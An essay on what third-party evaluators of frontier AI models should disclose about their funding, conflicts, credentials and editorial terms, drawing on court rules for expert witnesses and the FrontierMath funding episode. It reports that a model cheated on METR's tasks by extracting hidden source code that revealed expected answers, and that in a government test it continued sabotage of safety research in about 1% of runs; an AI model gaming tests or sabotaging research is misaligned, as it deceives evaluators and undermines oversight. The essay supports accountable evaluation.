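# What Third-Party Evaluators of Frontier AI Models Should Disclose About Themselves

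## Who evaluates frontier models and why their readers need disclosure

A third-party evaluation of an AI model is a test of the model, or a review of its developer's safety claims, by a person or organisation separate from the developer. Most such evaluations concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time of their release, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or biological design, and for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Developers use the findings in deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Governments, customers and journalists use them to decide how far to believe the developer.

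Third-party evaluation is young and mostly voluntary. In late September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Yet the evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that no common standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports contain, although several have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1. So a reader may be reading a report from an unfamiliar organisation about a product they cannot inspect, and the report may not disclose the terms under which it was written.

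### From access to publication

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in a limited preview on 26 June 2026, had a fairly ordinary evaluation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, carried it out. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer of the guardrails that make a model refuse requests. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and updated answers to a METR questionnaire on risk. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

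METR then ran its usual suite of software tasks. The suite is used to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was hard to estimate because METR detected more cheating than it had with any public model on the same test software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its normal rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted them as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours. When it excluded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, which is so wide that it gives almost no information. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

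METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own risk framework. Because the time horizon could not support that judgement, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI.

METR published its findings in a post on the same day that OpenAI covered them in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its capabilities, risks and tests.) The card gave METR's work one paragraph, which OpenAI labelled as its own summary and which links to the post. The paragraph included the cheating, METR's doubts about the measurement and the conclusion about automated research, but left out all three figures and the terms on which METR had worked. It also added an explanation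 that METR had not offered, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. OpenAI kept the paragraph when it updated the card for general release. Both versions call the linked post METR's "full report", though METR's website titles it a summary.

The terms matter here because they concern editorial control, the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published. OpenAI has complete editorial control over its system card and had some over METR's post. METR opened the post by telling readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. In a footnote, METR explained that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR had changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of it. But that understanding was informal, and OpenAI kept the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that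 depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. People who read only the system card would not learn about these terms or METR's warning.

Findings can also appear in only one of the two places, or in neither. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant. In the same survey, one company said that it uses outside organisations for evaluation but prefers not to name them.

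### Insiders, contractors and outsiders

Most of the tests in a system card are the developer's own. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, as saying that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In-house testing does have an advantage, because developers can build tests from material that an outsider would struggle to assemble. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6 used 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

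Developers also bring in outsiders to test models on their behalf. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), who together spoke 45 languages, according to its filing for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Although these testers are external, the company recruits them and decides what to do with their results. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists red teaming separately from the company's work with third-party testing organisations and government institutes.

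To judge whether an evaluation is third-party, it helps more to ask who chose the questions, who ran the test and who signed the conclusion than whether the evaluator was paid. METR took no money for testing GPT-5.6 Sol and still needed OpenAI's approval to publish, while a paid firm could in principle negotiate full freedom to publish its findings. Different parties may also choose the questions, run the test and sign the conclusion. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran a test of viral-vector design that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had written. An outsider's test run by the developer is better than nothing, but it is not a third-party evaluation.

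The independent outsiders themselves come in several kinds:

- Non-profits are the most common, at least among the names that recur in press coverage such as CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. SecureBio, which specialises in catastrophic biological risk, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and concluded that it could give substantial help to some actors, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience.
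- For-profit firms include the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic announced in September 2026 as its partner for an embedded assessment, one in which outsiders get employee-like access to the developer.
- Government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute. It looked for signs that GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case when nothing prompted the model to do so. When the institute dropped the model into sabotage already under way, the model carried on in about 1% of runs.
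- Academic groups include Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which produces the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. At the workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, an OpenAI manager named it as a project on which her company had collaborated.
- Benchmark makers publish standing tests and rankings. OpenAI cited one of them, Artificial Analysis, when it launched GPT-5.6, to show Sol within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5 at roughly half the estimated cost.

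Readers can tell little about an evaluator's independence from the kind of organisation it is, and some evaluators fit more than one category. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose a company, Scale AI, as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company's research arm had also co-created Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark for the most advanced systems. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that Scale's main business is supplying training data for AI. Readers of Scale's test results would want to know whether the developer of the tested model was also a Scale customer.

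### What developers want from outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, sets out the developers' view in its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). The report gives outside assessment three functions.

Confirmation means checking work that the developer has already done. The assessor may re-run the developer's tests, examine whether they measure what the developer thinks they measure, or check the reasoning from the evidence to the claim that a model is safe. These checks do not always support the developer's claim. METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic to review the company's argument that its models posed a very low catastrophic risk through automated research and development, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

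Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods chosen by the assessor. Examples include METR's time-horizon suite and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The Forum would also let internal assessors do some of this work if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that ran the original tests, which stretches the meaning of "third party" a long way.

Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff that it lacks. For instance, OpenAI showed unpublished scenarios of new biological threats to selected third parties, whose input contributed to six new tasks for testing its safeguards. Such work improves the developer's internal assessment, which the public may never see.

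The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement a developer's internal processes and do not replace them. It gives respectable reasons: internal teams know their systems best, outside methods vary in quality, few people have both AI skills and expertise in fields such as biosecurity, and different assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. To protect trade secrets, it also wants assessors to receive only the information they need.

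Still, the Forum writes mostly for developers. It lists independent judgement among the marks of a good assessment, along with recommendations that can inform the developer's decisions, but it does not ask assessors to disclose their funding or ties. That omission makes sense for developers, who already know whom they paid, what access they gave and what the contract allows, but public readers know these things only if someone discloses them.

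### Why few readers can check the work

In most of science, a sceptical reader can in principle repeat the experiment. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that replicating a frontier model evaluation is hard even for an assessor with the developer's cooperation, because it requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. Readers usually have neither. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree one, with the filters for biological content switched off, and the public cannot access that combination. Evaluators also often keep their test questions private, because a model trained on them will score too high. Most logs stay private too, though results can depend heavily on how the evaluator interprets them. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how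 it treated runs that only METR and OpenAI could inspect.

Reviews of documents raise the same difficulty. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and later a revised version. When METR (2026) published its reviews in March, it said it expected Anthropic to update the public text to reflect the revision. Until then, readers could not compare the public text with the version METR was vouching for.

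METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations of models between March 2023 and September 2026. It marks twelve as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. All three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone with enough hardware can download, so an outsider could at least start from the same model. The evaluators who can report the most about the leading closed models are those the developer gave access to.

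Readers also cannot rely on a licence or a professional register. At the 2024 Stanford workshop, OpenAI manager Lama Ahmad said there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust on which subjects, and a year later the Forum still described accreditation as at an early stage. Readers therefore have to ask who did the work, what they stood to gain or lose, and what the developer could stop them from saying.

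An evaluator's duty to disclose is usually limited to material facts about itself, meaning facts likely to change how a reasonable reader weighs the report. METR applied something like this test when it explained that it was mentioning OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions because it expected some readers would want to know. The right is plainly material because it affects what METR could have told readers if the results had been worse.

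### Disclosing, removing, managing and verifying

Much of what an evaluator might disclose concerns conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. Saying that an evaluator has one is therefore not an accusation. Examples in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) include reliance on a single client, shares in an AI company and the prospect of a later job there.

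People often run together four different responses to a conflict. METR's practice, as NPR reported it, illustrates most of them.

METR has stated that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its projects have close personal relationships with such staff. It has also written that its access to unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. These disclosures let readers discount METR's findings if they see fit, but they don't remove the relationships or the incentive.

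An evaluator removes a conflict of interest by giving up the stake that creates it. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it lacks one obvious reason to please them. But removal tends to be partial, and METR still receives free access to the companies' models, which has some value.

Managing a conflict means leaving the stake in place and limiting its effect on the work, for example by having a second person check the results. METR says it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it balances the skills a project needs against potential bias. Recusal means keeping a person with a conflict out of the affected evaluation. It is somewhere between managing and removing the conflict, because it removes the person's stake from that evaluation but the organisation still employs someone who has it.

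Verifying a disclosure means that someone other than the evaluator checks whether it is true and complete. The checker would need to see accounts, contracts or shareholdings, which ordinary readers cannot get. Without verification, readers may be unable to tell an honest, thorough disclosure from a careless one, and they have to take even an evaluator as open as METR at its word.

Removing a conflict is probably the best of these options where it is easy, but the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. Barring everyone with a tie might leave hardly anyone competent to do the testing. If so, many conflicts will remain,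 and readers need to know about them.

Evaluators do not always acknowledge potential conflicts of interest. Accenture evaluates Anthropic from the inside and also has a separate business relationship with another part of the company, under which it promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the two press releases announcing the evaluation partnership did not acknowledge or address this potential conflict. Their readers cannot tell whether Accenture has separated its evaluators from the colleagues who sell Anthropic's products or has done nothing.

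## Credentials and the court rules on expert reports

Judges and juries face much the same problem as readers of a model evaluation. They have to weigh the opinion of an expert whose work they can't repeat, on a subject they don't know, and one side in the case is usually paying the expert. US and English courts therefore have written rules on what experts must disclose about themselves. Although these rules don't bind AI model evaluators, they are detailed, and judges have had decades to see what happens when experts don't follow them.

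### What a US expert report contains

Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone hired to give expert testimony to prepare and sign a written report. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the rule doesn't cover a doctor who treated the plaintiff and wasn't hired for the lawsuit, although the other side can still question that doctor before trial.

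Judges often quote the rule when lawyers argue over a deficient report. An order published by Justia and another from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2014) between them give all six items that the report must contain:

- The expert must state every opinion they will express, with the basis and reasons for it. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol would do fairly well here, because METR explained that its conclusion about automated research did not rest on its own time-horizon measurement.
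- The expert must give the facts or data they considered. "Considered" is wider than "relied on", so an expert who read an inconvenient study and dismissed it still has to list it.
- The expert must attach any exhibits that will summarise or support the opinions. An evaluator's exhibits would be charts, test questions and sample transcripts of the model's behaviour.
- The expert must give their qualifications, including everything they have published in the previous ten years.
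- The expert must list the other cases in which they testified during the previous four years, at trial or in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial). The closest equivalent for an evaluator is a list of its earlier evaluations and the developers concerned.
- The expert must state the pay for both the study and the testimony. Saying "I was paid" is not enough.

The lists of publications and past testimony are mainly for the other side's lawyers, who search them for statements that contradict what the expert says now. An expert who told another court three years ago that a method was worthless will have trouble defending that method now.

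Rule 26 also gives experts some privacy. Since 2010 the other side generally can't obtain an expert's drafts or most of the expert's correspondence with the lawyers. It can obtain the parts about the expert's pay, any facts or data from the lawyers that the expert considered, and any assumptions from the lawyers that the expert relied on. The same exceptions would suit a model evaluation. METR doesn't need to publish every email it exchanged with OpenAI, but readers need to know that OpenAI supplied some of the benchmark scores behind METR's conclusion.

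### When an item is missing

The duty to disclose continues after the expert hands in the report. Under Rule 26(e), the side that hired the expert must correct the report or the expert's deposition testimony if either turns out to be materially incomplete or wrong. Corrections are due by the deadline for final pretrial disclosures, normally 30 days before trial. People may cite a published evaluation for years, so it has no comparable end point. If an evaluator discovers that its listed biologist never reviewed the biology results, it should probably add a dated correction to the report itself.

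Under Rule 37(c)(1), a side that fails to disclose what Rule 26 requires can't use the missing information, or the witness, at a hearing or trial unless the failure was "substantially justified" or is harmless. The judge can add or substitute other sanctions, such as making the side pay costs or telling the jury about the failure. To decide whether a failure is harmless, judges commonly ask whether it surprised the other side, whether there is time to cure the surprise, and whether anyone acted in bad faith.

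In *Nguyen v. IBP* (1995), a federal case in Kansas, an expert could not give a proper list of his past testimony because he hadn't kept the records. The judge held that poor record-keeping did not justify the failure, and that the list must include at least the court, the parties, the case number, and whether the expert testified at trial or by deposition. Without these details, the other side can't find the transcript. The ruling has a fairly direct lesson for evaluators, because a statement like "we have worked with several leading developers" is about as uninformative as "I have testified in several cases".

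A court can exclude part of an expert's report and keep the rest. In the order that Justia published, the judge had already told a plaintiff what to add to his expert's report. The defendant moved to strike the amended version too, arguing that it still lacked the rule's mandatory contents, and the judge granted the motion in part and denied it in part. Lawyers also dispute how much detail a report needs. In the Texas case, a group of plaintiffs objected that an expert, Dr. Plunkett, had given no detailed list of the documents she relied on. The reply was that exclusion would be a "drastic remedy" and that the plaintiffs' precedents predated the 2010 changes to the rules.

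### Being qualified and disclosing it

A separate rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 702, governs whether the qualifications an expert discloses are good enough for the question at hand. It lets a witness give an opinion if they are "qualified as an expert by knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", as quoted in Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. The rule doesn't require a degree, so someone who has spent ten years breaking into corporate networks for a living could qualify on skill and experience.

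An amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 took effect on 1 December 2023, after six years of committee work described by the committee's reporter, Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. The committee acted because many courts had been leaving it to juries to deal with expert opinions that had weak foundations. Under the amended text, published by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the side offering the expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The judge decides whether the witness is qualified and the evidence admissible, and only then does the jury decide how much weight to give it (DLA Piper, 2023).

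An eminent virologist who leaves out her past testimony may be excluded under Rule 37, and a cardiologist with a flawless CV may be excluded under Rule 702 if the case depends on a brain scan. Even a qualified expert's results may be unreliable. METR is well qualified to measure time horizons, but it considered none of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. A judge might well have kept those figures from a jury despite METR's credentials.

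Readers of an evaluation have to do all of this for themselves. An evaluator may disclose its staff's doctorates, but no one has ruled on whether those doctorates equip them to judge how much a model helps with designing a virus. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for qualified evaluators, but a reader of a voluntary report usually has only the evaluator's own account of its qualifications.

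### The English civil rules

Rule 35.10 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (2016) requires an expert's report in an English civil case to comply with Practice Direction 35, which the Ministry of Justice publishes. The practice direction requires "details of the expert's qualifications", but not a list of publications from the past ten years or a list of past cases.

It is stricter than the US rule in what it requires experts to disclose about who did the work. For any test or experiment used in the report, the expert must say who carried it out, what that person's qualifications are, and whether the expert supervised it. The expert must also state the substance of all material instructions. For an evaluator, that would mean telling readers what the developer asked it to examine and what to leave alone.

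Experts must say when a question falls outside their expertise and when they lack the information to reach a firm view. They must tell all the parties if they later change their minds on something material. At the end of the report, they sign a statement that it gives their true and complete professional opinions, and that they understand they could face contempt of court proceedings for making a false statement without an honest belief in its truth.

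An English court may also give a poor report less weight. Bond Solon's *Expert Witness* describes a claim against a surgeon and a clinic in which each defendant relied on a different expert in Belgian law. The judge, Master Cook, found that the report for the surgeon did not comply with Part 35 and said it carried little weight. He then ruled that there was an arguable case against the surgeon but none against the clinic.

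Surprisingly, Practice Direction 35 does not list pay or conflicts of interest among the contents of an expert report. The Court of Appeal has dealt with undisclosed ties in at least two well-known cases.

In *Toth v Jarman* (2006), a father sued a family doctor over the death of his young son after a dangerous fall in blood sugar. He lost at trial, then learned that the defence's medical expert had sat on a committee of the Medical Defence Union, the body defending the doctor, and that nobody had told the court. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal. It held that a conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify an expert, but that the side calling the expert should disclose it as early as possible so that the court can judge how serious it is. It also suggested that experts should declare in their reports that they have no conflicts other than any they have disclosed.

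The expert in *EXP v Barker* (2017) did more damage to his own side. A woman who had suffered a brain haemorrhage sued a neuroradiologist, Dr Barker, for missing an aneurysm on a scan twelve years earlier. Dr Barker's expert, Dr Molyneux, had helped to train him, worked with him and written a paper with him. He did not mention this in his report, and much of it came out only when the other side's lawyer cross-examined him. The trial judge came close to excluding his evidence, but admitted it, gave it much less weight and found for the woman. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision and said the judge would have been entitled to exclude the evidence.

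Although the two cases had different results, both courts were prepared to hear from an expert with a tie, and neither would let the expert or the expert's side decide alone whether the tie mattered. Both cases involved small fields where specialists tend to know each other, as they do in AI evaluation. Dr Molyneux might have been a usable witness if he had disclosed the training and the joint paper on the first page of his report.

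### Facts that damage an expert's credibility

English criminal courts go further and call for disclosure of facts that count against the expert. The current rules, the Criminal Procedure Rules 2025, came into force on 6 October 2025 and consolidated the 2020 Rules with nine sets of amendments, according to the Academy of Experts' *Criminal Procedure Rules changes for experts*. *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* (2025) keep the ten headings on expert evidence from the version they replaced.

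*Part 19 Expert Evidence*, whose wording the consolidation took over, requires experts to give their qualifications, relevant experience and accreditation. Their duty to the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying them. They must also tell the side that commissioned them about anything that might reasonably be thought capable of undermining the reliability of their opinion or "detracting from the credibility or impartiality of the expert". That side must then serve notice of it, with the report, on the court and the other parties.

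Criminal Practice Directions give examples of what counts. Paragraph 7.1.4, as the Crown Prosecution Service quotes it, includes:

- any fee that depends in any way on the outcome of the case
- any conflict of interest, other than a potential one already disclosed in the report
- adverse judicial comment
- any case in which an appeal succeeded because of a deficiency in the expert's evidence
- any adverse finding, disciplinary proceedings or other criticism by a professional or regulatory body.

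Counsel's *The competence of experts in criminal proceedings* traces the list to April 2019 and adds another item, a lack of accreditation. In 2023 the judges widened the list by extending adverse judicial comment to cover the company or other body the expert works for, as the Expert Witness Institute's *Criminal Procedure Rules new Criminal Practice Directions* reported. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025), in force since 18 November 2025, added warnings from regulators and requires disclosure of an adverse finding even if the expert has since resolved it. The government's guide to the rules, *Criminal Procedure Rules 2025 and Criminal Practice Directions 2023*, still listed this amendment as the latest in December 2025.

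Requiring experts to report problems they have fixed, though it may seem harsh, lets a court consider the finding and the fix together. The court may decide that neither matters, but it can't make that judgment if the expert has already made it in private.

Few judges or regulators criticise AI evaluators, so an evaluator that applied the list literally would have almost nothing to disclose. The equivalents would be an earlier evaluation that the organisation had to withdraw, serious errors that others found in one of its benchmarks, or a published finding that a team member had misreported results. A lack of accreditation matters less here than in forensic science, because accreditation of AI assessors is still at an early stage.

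Evaluators could copy another requirement of the 2025 amendment almost unchanged. Experts in many disciplines must now name the code of practice they follow and confirm that they complied with it, apart from any exceptions they list in a schedule. For each exception, they must explain why it creates no material risk to the reliability of their opinion, or what they did to reduce the risk. An evaluator that has adopted a standard such as AEF-1 could attach the same kind of schedule to each report, which would be more informative than a statement that it "follows" the standard.

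### No credentials, inflated credentials and hidden facts

Disclosure of credentials can go wrong in three ways, and the harm to readers is different in each.

An evaluator may list no qualifications. This is careless, and a US court could exclude an expert's evidence for it, but readers can see the omission. If a report on biological risk mentions no biologist, they can ask the evaluator about it or give the report less weight. The evaluator can fix the omission by adding the qualifications.

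Overstating qualifications is worse than omitting them because it misleads readers and gives them no reason to ask. *Expert witness and the criminal courts* (2015) says English courts were once "unduly lax" about the competence of supposed experts, and cites Gene Morrison as an example. Morrison worked as a forensic expert for more than twenty years using degrees he had bought from a website, until a court jailed him in 2007. Fraud on that scale is presumably rare among AI evaluators, but an organisation could more plausibly describe its team as including biosecurity specialists when none of them worked on the evaluation in question. Similarly, the clinic in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, a 2016 US Supreme Court case, used billing codes that implied qualifications its staff lacked.

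Hiding an unfavourable fact is the hardest failure to detect, because everything in the report may be true. Dr Molyneux really was a distinguished neuroradiologist. A longer CV might not have helped, since a reader could miss a joint paper with Dr Barker among a hundred others.

The best way to uncover hidden facts is probably to ask evaluators specific questions and require signed answers, even when the answer is "none". If a report doesn't mention past criticism, readers can't tell whether there was none or the evaluator chose not to discuss it. An evaluator that withdrew an evaluation in the last four years could leave that out of a report, but it would have to lie to sign a statement that it had withdrawn none. Most people are more reluctant to lie than to leave something out, and a lie is easier to punish.

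### Which skills bear on which claim

Evaluators should disclose who was competent to support each claim in an evaluation, because different claims can require different skills. A general statement that the team is "expert in AI safety" doesn't help much.

| Claim in the evaluation | Skills that bear on it | Evidence worth giving |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives substantial help with biological weapons | Laboratory virology or microbiology, computational biology, biosecurity | Relevant laboratory work, publications, role in this evaluation |
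| The model can break into computer systems | Offensive security | Vulnerabilities found, professional testing experience, competition results |
| The model can't do a task | Elicitation | Scores obtained on known tests compared with the developer's own |
| The model's time horizon is about 11 hours | Statistics, measurement of human performance | Earlier measurements and how well they held up |
| The model does not sabotage research | Design of behavioural experiments, reading of transcripts | Past cases of hidden misbehaviour found or missed |
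| The developer's safety argument is sound | Safety engineering, experience of AI development | Earlier reviews, including those that rejected an argument |

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and other effort used to get the best performance from a model. It deserves more attention than it gets in lists of credentials, because every claim that a model can't do something depends on it. Suppose a professor of virology asks a model twenty questions in a plain chat window and gets poor answers. The professor is well qualified to judge the answers, but those qualifications don't show whether the same model would have given good answers with a search tool and fifty tries at each question.

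There's no degree in elicitation, and an evaluator's track record is better evidence of skill than a job title such as "research engineer". If an evaluator runs a public test on a model and gets a score well below the developer's, its elicitation may be weak, or the developer's score may be inflated. Readers would want to see the comparison in either case. Elicitation skill also goes out of date quickly because new models respond to different prompts and tools, so the last year of work is probably more relevant than a ten-year list of publications.

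Subject specialists may also lack skill in statistics. A team without a competent statistician could have reported METR's 71-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol and left out the interval, which showed that the estimate was almost meaningless.

SecureBio found that the same model could help laboratory scientists with little computing experience. Judging that requires knowing both what such scientists can already do at the bench and how hard the computing would be for them without the model, so one specialist may not be enough. If one person does know both, the evaluator should say so, because that isn't typical.

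### Teams, individuals and AI agents

US court rules require an individual's credentials because an individual signs the report and answers questions about it. But evaluations usually come from organisations, and it would be artificial to insist that one author be competent in virology, elicitation and statistics.

A list of the whole organisation's credentials can mislead, because it may include an outstanding cryptographer who had no part in the evaluation. The English civil rule is a better model because it requires a report to say who carried out each test and what qualifications they had. An evaluator following it would identify who designed the biology questions, built the tools around the model, analysed the results and signed the conclusion, and give their qualifications. The organisation's own record belongs in the disclosure too, because an organisation tends to keep its test software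 and review habits even when staff leave. The English criminal courts now ask for adverse comment about the body an expert works for, for the same reason.

Evaluators can use AI agents to write test code, grade answers and search thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating, so a growing share of the work may have no person whose qualifications can be listed. The agents have no qualifications in the sense used in court rules, and a human author who lists her doctorate may have read only a small sample of what the agents graded or flagged.

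The Civil Justice Council, which advises on English civil procedure, included the use of AI in preparing experts' reports in the terms of reference for its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). It proposed that experts should explain how they have used AI, according to Mondaq's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*. Lawyers would have to declare when AI has generated evidence on which the court is to rely, but would not have to declare administrative uses, according to Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*. The consultation closed on 14 April 2026, and Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* expected the final report later that year.

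The same distinction would work for evaluations. Readers don't need to know that an agent fixed the spelling or formatted a chart, but they do need to know if it decided which of a model's runs counted as cheating, because that decision can greatly change the model's time horizon. The evaluator should name the agent's underlying model and say what the agent decided, how many of its decisions a person checked, and how often the two disagreed. It should also say who makes the agent, because a model used to grade another model from the same developer may have the same blind spots.

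### Whether to name evaluators

Naming people lets readers check their credentials. A reader can look up a named person's publications, confirm their last job and notice that they once wrote a paper with the developer's head of safety. Only the evaluator can verify a description like "a virologist with fifteen years' experience". The tie in *EXP v Barker* would have been almost impossible to discover if Dr Molyneux had been identified only as "a senior neuroradiologist".

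The case against naming individual evaluators is serious. Some of them handle unreleased models with the safeguards off, or know which questions about pathogens a model answers well. A public list of these people would help anyone who wanted to hack, bribe or threaten them. Junior staff might also face harassment over a conclusion they did not control, and a small organisation may struggle to recruit biologists if the job puts them on such a list.

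Courts have faced this conflict too. The 2025 criminal rules include a procedure for witness anonymity orders. Under the legislation behind them, a court can hide a witness's identity only if that is necessary, for example to protect someone's safety, and only if the defendant can still have a fair trial. The public and the defendant may not know the witness's name, but the judge, who is independent, normally does and has decided that the secrecy is justified.

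Evaluators could adopt something similar. One or two senior people would sign the report by name and take responsibility for it. The report would describe the other contributors by role and qualifications, and an outside body would hold their names and confirm the descriptions. The signatories probably can't avoid exposure, but senior staff at evaluation organisations tend to be public figures already.

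A developer that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model will usually know who they are, even if the evaluator withholds their names from the public. The developer has the strongest interest in the result, and it can still offer the evaluator's staff jobs or put pressure on them, while readers can't see whether anyone took a job there. Security is therefore a good reason to keep the names from the public, but not from everyone outside the developer and the evaluator.

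### What courts have and published reports lack

The comparison with courts is weak in one respect, because a published evaluation faces no cross-examination and no judge. In court, a lawyer with a motive to find flaws can use the disclosures to cross-examine the expert, and the judge can exclude the witness.

Evaluators should disclose at least as much as expert witnesses do. In *EXP v Barker* the written report left out the connection, and questioning in court brought it to light. Where no one will question the evaluator, the report itself has to disclose any such connection. It also has to be easier to use. A barrister may read ten years of someone's papers, but a journalist on deadline won't, so an evaluator should point to the relevant paper or past job instead of leaving readers to find it in a CV.

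Evaluators who decide what to disclose must look for facts that could discredit them, as a hostile lawyer would. They are badly placed to do this because people tend to think their own ties are harmless. *Toth v Jarman* left the judgement to the court. An evaluator has no court to decide for it, so it should disclose more than feels necessary, including facts that a critic might raise but that it believes would not change a reasonable reader's mind.

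Public criticism can roughly substitute for some features of a trial. Academics, rival evaluators and the developer can criticise a published report for years, and some of them know far more about the subject than a barrister would. But they can't compel the evaluator to answer, and they often can't get access to the model. Credentials are one of the few parts of a frontier evaluation that an outsider can check with a search engine, which is a fairly strong reason to make them specific.

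The court rules also require more disclosure than most evaluations need. They were developed for experts whom one side hires to help it win, whereas METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Listing ten years of publications for each of fifteen contributors would add pages that few people would read. A standing page of biographies, with dates, would cover most of the disclosure. Each report would then need only a paragraph on who did what and any unfavourable facts relevant to the evaluation.

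A judge can refuse to hear an expert who has disclosed nothing, but third-party evaluators of AI models currently face no equivalent penalty. A developer can cite an evaluation in its system card whether or not anyone knows who carried it out. Governments that rely on these reports could create a penalty by disregarding any evaluation that lacks a signed statement of who did the work and what qualified them to do it.

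## Funding, investments and staff ties

Well-qualified evaluators can still have reasons to prefer one result to another. FrontierMath is probably the best-known case in AI evaluation where readers learned too late about a possible conflict of interest. The benchmark is a set of very hard mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The public, and many of the mathematicians, didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could read most of the answers.

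### The FrontierMath benchmark

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation approached several possible funders before partnering with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. The technology investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the benchmark.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so they shouldn't have been in any model's training data, and leading models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2% of them. The first version of Epoch's paper didn't mention OpenAI. Epoch's contract with OpenAI required it to get permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement, but OpenAI gave it only ahead of announcing its o3 model on 20 December.

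*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's demonstration. Epoch then announced its partnership with OpenAI and updated its paper to thank the company for its support, but it still didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

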